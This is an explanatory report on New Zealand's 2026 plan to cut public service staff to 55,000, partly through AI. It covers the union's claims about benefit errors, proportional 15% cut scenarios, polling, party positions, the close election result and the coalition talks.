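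In October the Public Service Association argued that earlier cuts were already harming the public. It said 6,270 pensioners had missed Winter Energy Payments and the Ministry of Social Development had wrongly cut the main or supplementary benefits of 14,450 people. It blamed this on the loss of "hundreds of jobs" at the ministry. It also said the country's geohazard monitoring centre had shut down twice within a few days because of staff shortages. The union did not give either agency's explanation.

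The errors were serious for the people affected, but the union's account of their cause is incomplete. MSD made large cuts in 2024 but had since begun to grow again. The May plan's budget cuts do not reach MSD until July 2027, so they cannot have caused the errors.

The earlier job losses could still have played a part. A ministry may hire case managers while still lacking enough specialists to test its computer systems. The 6,270 people who missed the automatic Winter Energy Payment equal about 0.7% of the number who receive it. An error of this kind usually begins with a faulty rule or record, and how soon someone notices depends on staff. The union had made that more careful argument in August. Testing it would require knowing when the errors began, who used to check for them and whether those people had left.

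MSD first used Parliament's new law on automated decisions for only two caregiver payments, so the law does not explain the errors in main benefits. The errors are also weak evidence about AI, because MSD's automatic payments follow fixed rules.

The monitoring centre watches for earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic activity and landslides around the clock. A direct link between staffing and the shutdowns is plausible, because one understaffed shift can force the centre to close even if total staff numbers have fallen only slightly. However, a state-owned research institute runs the centre, and its staff do not count towards the 55,000 target. Public science was also under pressure before the May plan. 1News reported that month that around 700 publicly funded science roles had gone since 2023. The shutdowns show what can happen when a round-the-clock service is short of staff, but they are not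 evidence that anyone had tried to replace those staff with AI.

As a remedy, the union proposes a "public good test" that public bodies would have to carry out before a major restructuring. Employment law requires an agency to consult its staff, but nobody has to consult the people who use its services. Under the test, the agency would assess the effects on those services, on Māori and disadvantaged groups, and on the skills and safety of the remaining staff. The published criteria do not include how much money a restructuring would save or whether technology could do the work, and a minister would need to know both to judge whether a cut was worthwhile.

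### Equal shares

In October the Public Service Commission asked each public service chief executive for options to shrink the workforce by 15%, according to a report in The Post described by Tilo (2026) in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts*. The Commission wanted broad scenarios in which every department took an equal and proportionate share of the cuts. It said it was not asking agencies to make decisions, and that the next government could use the work if it kept the job target.

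The Public Service Association's *Revealed* (2026) later publicised more of the instruction, drawing on the Commission's Official Information Act response of 26 November. Chief executives were to identify cuts "proportionally and equally" and to keep the work on a "need-to-know basis". Their final plans were due on 27 November, nearly three weeks after the election and while parties were still negotiating a coalition. The Post had reported a mid-November deadline, which may have been for an earlier draft or may have moved.

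The Commission withheld every agency's plan. The union called this secrecy "appalling" and argued that there was no reason for it if nobody had made a decision. Keeping early options confidential avoids worrying staff about cuts that may never happen. But it also made it harder for parties negotiating over the job target to find out what they needed to know about the target's effect on services. The union went too far when it described the instruction as "ordering every department to cut by the same share", since the Commission had asked for options.

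Roche had expected some of this work in June, when he told Interest.co.nz that the public service had a few months to "reimagine a very different operating model" and prepare advice for the incoming government. Cutting every department by the same percentage is much simpler than designing a new model.

A 15% cut is slightly more than the target requires, since it would reduce 63,912 FTE to about 54,300. However, Cabinet papers cited by The Post suggest that departments also have to make room for roughly 2,400 new roles that ministers funded in Budgets over two years. Departments would then have to remove more than 11,000 existing posts. If they filled all the new roles and then cut total staff by 15%, about 56,400 would remain, which is still above the target, so they would need to cut about 17% instead.

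Cutting every department by the same share is hard to reconcile with the idea that cuts will be based on what AI can do, because AI can save far more time in some departments than in others. Suppose two departments have 1,000 staff each, and AI could replace the work of 250 people in one and 50 in the other. Together they could lose 300 people, or 15%. If each loses 150 instead, the first keeps 100 people it no longer needs, while the second is 100 short and gives the public a worse service.

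An equal share can still be a useful starting point for planning. If every chief executive describes the effects of a 15% cut, ministers can compare the answers and then cut more where the harm is small. An equal share also stops a department claiming from the start that its work is too important to change. It would be better, though, to ask each department for several options, such as cuts of 5%, 15% and 25%, and for the work that AI or simpler processes would take over in each. Ministers could then see where a deeper cut was possible, which they cannot tell from a single percentage.

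The same Cabinet papers warned that savings from AI and other digital tools might take time to appear, and that agencies might respond to a tight limit by hiring more contractors and consultants. The risk is greatest in departments where AI can do little of the work but which must make the same cut as others. Contractors are not included in the staff count, so such a department could meet its share of the job target while paying contractors to do the work.

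## How did the public and the parties respond, and who will decide?

Chief executives' plans to cut staff were due on 27 November 2026, the day the Electoral Commission published the final result of the general election. The governing parties had won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. To stay in power, they need the support of Opportunity, a small centrist party that had called the cuts "arbitrary, severe and unplanned".

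### The union's poll

On 25 June the PSA released a poll it had commissioned from the research company Talbot Mills. According to the PSA, 53% of New Zealanders opposed the government's plan for AI to replace some of the 9,000 public servants it wanted to cut.

The text of the release does not give the question, the sample size, the dates or the other answers, so the 53% is hard to interpret. If 40% supported the plan, opinion was fairly evenly divided, but if only 20% did and the rest were unsure, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one. With a sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 56%.

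The union said the result showed that people rejected the plan and that they did not believe AI could replace public service workers. These are different views. Someone may think AI can do the work and still oppose the job losses, or support a smaller public service but doubt the technology. If the question mentioned 9,000 job losses, some people may have been objecting to those and not to AI.

No independent New Zealand poll on AI in government appears to exist for comparison with the union's. Polls abroad used different questions. The Union of National Employees' *New poll finds majority of Canadians oppose deep federal public service cuts* reports that 51% of 2,000 adults surveyed for another Canadian union opposed laying off tens of thousands of federal workers. Respondents also preferred people to chatbots when dealing with federal benefits. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine,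 described Canadians as split on AI in public services.

A British poll found similar unease about losing the "human touch", according to Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*. Rachel Charlton of the consultancy Deloitte said people needed reassurance that AI would free up front-line workers' time. Nicola Willis had promised much the same. The foreign findings are less relevant to payroll and other office work, where Willis wanted more automation, because the public rarely deals with the people who do it.

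### The union's election campaign

The PSA launched its election campaign in Auckland on the day it released the poll. It told voters that the coalition "must go" and made five main requests of the next government:

- Fund public services, including science, to meet growing demand, reverse the planned job cuts and drop the 1% target for the size of the public service.
- Fund the health system properly and abandon any move towards privatisation.
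- Settle care and support workers' pay equity claim within 100 days, restore the pay equity law and commit to settling 33 cancelled claims. (Pay equity means that jobs done mainly by women pay as much as jobs of similar value done mainly by men.)
- Use AI to raise public servants' productivity, not "to simply cut roles".
- Begin reversing laws the union considers anti-worker, including planned cuts to sick and annual leave.

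The union's request about AI would allow some job losses. A department could, for example, introduce a system that improves its work and then not replace a few people who leave. But the union also wanted the government to reverse all the planned cuts, regardless of what AI could do. The union's open campaign against the coalition also partly supports Audrey Young's charge of partisanship.

In September the union invited every party likely to enter Parliament to its congress, but ACT and New Zealand First declined. Paul Goldsmith spoke on the first day, and the next day Chris Hipkins promised that a Labour government would apply the union's public good test before any restructuring, according to the Public Service Association's *Labour backs PSA’s call for public good test* (2026). He said there would be no restructuring or cost cutting "unless we understand the consequences of every decision".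 Taken literally, that standard is impossible to meet, because nobody can foresee every consequence of a restructuring.

### Where the parties stood

The parties disagreed more about the size of the public service than about AI.

| Party | The 55,000 target | AI in government |
|---|---|---|
| National | Supports it | Wants every public body to use AI |
| ACT | Wants deeper and faster cuts | No clear position in its statements on the cuts |
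| New Zealand First | Belonged to the government that set it, but opposed cuts to the foreign ministry | No clear position |
| Labour | Opposes it | Open to better use of technology |
| Greens | Would reverse the job cuts | Opposed the law on automated benefit decisions |
| Te Pāti Māori | No clear position | Criticised automated benefit decisions |
| Opportunity | Opposes "arbitrary" cuts | Wants a long-term strategy |

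ACT's case for a smaller public service does not depend on AI. In ACT's *Labour promises to protect the bureaucracy, whatever the cost*, David Seymour said the test should be whether a job is "actually worth what taxpayers are paying for". If a job fails that test, a department can abolish it without finding anyone or anything else to do the work. ACT proposed reducing the present government's 28 ministers to 18 and its 39 departments to 19.

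Labour objected to the target but not to all of the methods. Hipkins said some of them "could potentially be good things", according to rova's *Thousands of jobs to go as govt overhauls public service*. In the Labour Party's *Release* (2026), his colleague Camilla Belich said Willis was cutting jobs because National needed the money for tax cuts.

Even so, Labour did not promise to reverse all the cuts, although the PSA had asked for a clear commitment in August (Public Service Association, *PSA*, 2026). In October, Labour said it would reverse half of the additional cuts planned for the next Budget and all of those planned for later ones, according to the PSA's *Labour’s pay equity announcement first step but union campaign will continue* (2026). If this refers to the 5% cuts due in July 2027 and July 2028, Labour would have kept a total cut of about 4.5%, made up of the 2% already in force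 and half of the next 5%. Duane Leo replied that "all cuts should be reversed".

The Greens went further, announcing at the PSA's Wellington office on 15 October that they would reverse the 8,700 job cuts. In the Green Party's *Luxon's 'DOGE style cuts' will harm New Zealand*, Francisco Hernandez also opposed "disruptive mega mergers". He said earlier cuts had left doctors fixing printers and making beds. He gave no figures, but his example shows how cutting support staff can take time away from front-line work.

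Debbie Ngarewa-Packer, co-leader of Te Pāti Māori, also addressed the union's congress and promised to restore pay equity.

### Opportunity's position

In the week of the May announcement, Opportunity said it supported "efficient and right-sized public services" and more technology, but that the government was cutting without a plan. Opportunity's *Prosperity doesn’t start with a shredder* calls for a long-term strategy for AI in government services and warns against "pendulum politics", in which each new government undoes the last one's work.

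Opportunity's model was Inland Revenue, which Sir Brian Roche also cited in arguing for rapid change. The party said the tax department's digital programme began in 2011 under a National government and cost NZ$1.65 billion. A decade later, the department had reduced its staff by 1,600 through attrition and was saving at least NZ$100 million a year.

The example fits Opportunity's argument better than Roche's, because the government paid for the new systems first and reduced staff over many years. The job target requires a cut more than five times as large in three and a half years. But at NZ$100 million a year, the savings would take more than 16 years to cover the programme's cost, not counting any improvement in service or tax collection.

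### The election

New Zealand voted on 7 November. On the first count, the three governing parties had 67 of 131 seats, a majority. But leading National ministers Willis, Goldsmith and Chris Bishop all lost their seats, according to The Straits Times' *Bruising election result may push New Zealand ruling party further right* (2026). Neither Willis, who had announced the job target, nor Goldsmith, who had named the figure of 55,000, will be in the new Parliament.

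Richard Shaw, a politics professor at Massey University, said that without these ministers, the next government could move to the right and cut the public service further. At the time, the coalition still appeared to have a majority.

The coalition lost that majority in the final count. The count included special votes, such as those cast overseas, which typically favour the left. National finished with 40 seats and Labour with 36, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). The Greens won 17, ACT 13, New Zealand First 12, Opportunity seven and Te Pāti Māori five, according to News Wire's *Final New Zealand election count leaves the coalition one seat short* (2026), an article the site says AI wrote. Its figures add up to the coalition total Reuters reported.

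Labour, the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and Opportunity also have 65 seats between them, so they cannot form a majority either. Labour could govern only with help from a party on the other side, and it has again ruled out working with New Zealand First.

The election result does not clearly show what voters thought about the job cuts. Labour won slightly more party votes than National, but ACT and New Zealand First both gained seats, and the campaign covered many other issues.

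### The coalition talks

Christopher Luxon repeatedly promised during the campaign not to work with Opportunity. He dropped that promise after the final count and met the party's leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November. *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (Oliver, 2026) reports that Luxon's office called the meeting "constructive". At the start of December there was still no agreement, and Oliver thought a government was unlikely before the new year. The new Parliament must meet by 14 January, but there is no deadline for a deal.

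The parties had not agreed on how to negotiate. Seymour wanted a single agreement among all four parties, while Opportunity preferred to talk to National first, as Chapman (2026) explains in *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*. Winston Peters had ruled out working with Opportunity, and Wong had said she would not accept him as foreign minister. If the parties cannot agree, New Zealand may have to hold another election.

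Opportunity can accept the job target without breaking any of its five published conditions for supporting a government, although it would have to explain why it had changed its mind about the cuts. The conditions concern business competition, lobbying and political donations, a ten-year health plan, bottom trawling, and climate policy. Oliver, citing a Newsroom report, wrote that the party's official position on several of these was softer than its advertising.

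Opportunity's voters give it a reason to resist. In a November poll, two-thirds of them wanted the party to side with the left. Opportunity received 15.3% of party votes in the Wellington North electorate and 12.7% in Wellington Bays, according to the Public Service Association, compared with about 6% nationally. Wellington has more public servants than anywhere else in the country.

The PSA has urged Opportunity to demand the chief executives' confidential plans before signing a deal, and to insist on the public good test. The union called Opportunity "the one party that can stop these plans". Opportunity has that power if it is willing to vote against the government on the Budget, because the vote would be tied at 65 and a tied vote fails. If it abstained, the coalition could pass Budgets 65 to 58. Young suggested abstaining as the most workable choice, but it would give the party less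 influence over what departments do.

### What a new government could change

The 55,000 target would be the easiest part of the plan to drop. It is an "in-principle" decision by Cabinet, not a law, so ministers could abandon it, raise it or move the deadline without asking Parliament. For example, they could give departments until 2031, as officials earlier advised.

Dropping the target alone would save few jobs, because most departments would still have less money for salaries. But it would let a department keep its staff if it found the savings in property or contracts. This would be an easy concession for National to offer Opportunity, particularly if it came with a published AI strategy.

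Reversing the budget cuts would cost much more, because ministers already counted the savings in the May Budget. *Labour's Hidden Bill*, an attack on Labour's spending plans by Willis's National Party, puts the cost of cancelling both 5% cuts at NZ$2,751 million over four years. The source is partisan, but its yearly amounts match the Treasury's. The table compares that cost with Labour's October promise, assuming Labour would have kept half of the 2027 cut permanently.

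| Change | Cost in 2027/28 (NZ$ million) | Cost in each of the next three years | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel both 5% cuts | 393 | 786 | 2,751 |
| Cancel half of the first and all of the second | 197 | 590 | 1,965 |

Reversing the 2% cut as well, as the union wants, would add roughly NZ$106 million a year.

These are large sums compared with the money available. Each Budget has an operating allowance, which limits the new yearly spending it can add after counting savings and extra revenue. The allowances for the next three Budgets are NZ$2.4 billion each, which the Treasury's *Fiscal Strategy* (2026) calls "tight". Cancelling both 5% cuts would eventually take up about a third of one allowance, and Labour's version about a quarter. A new government could also raise taxes, borrow more or make savings elsewhere.

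The new government would have to decide before the first 5% cut takes effect in July 2027. Some departments have already proposed cuts during the caretaker period, and ministers cannot easily undo a restructuring once experienced staff have left. Splitting up the new super-ministry would mean another reorganisation and more of the disruption that the union and Opportunity criticise. The law on automated benefit decisions would be harder to change than the job target, because only Parliament can amend or repeal it.
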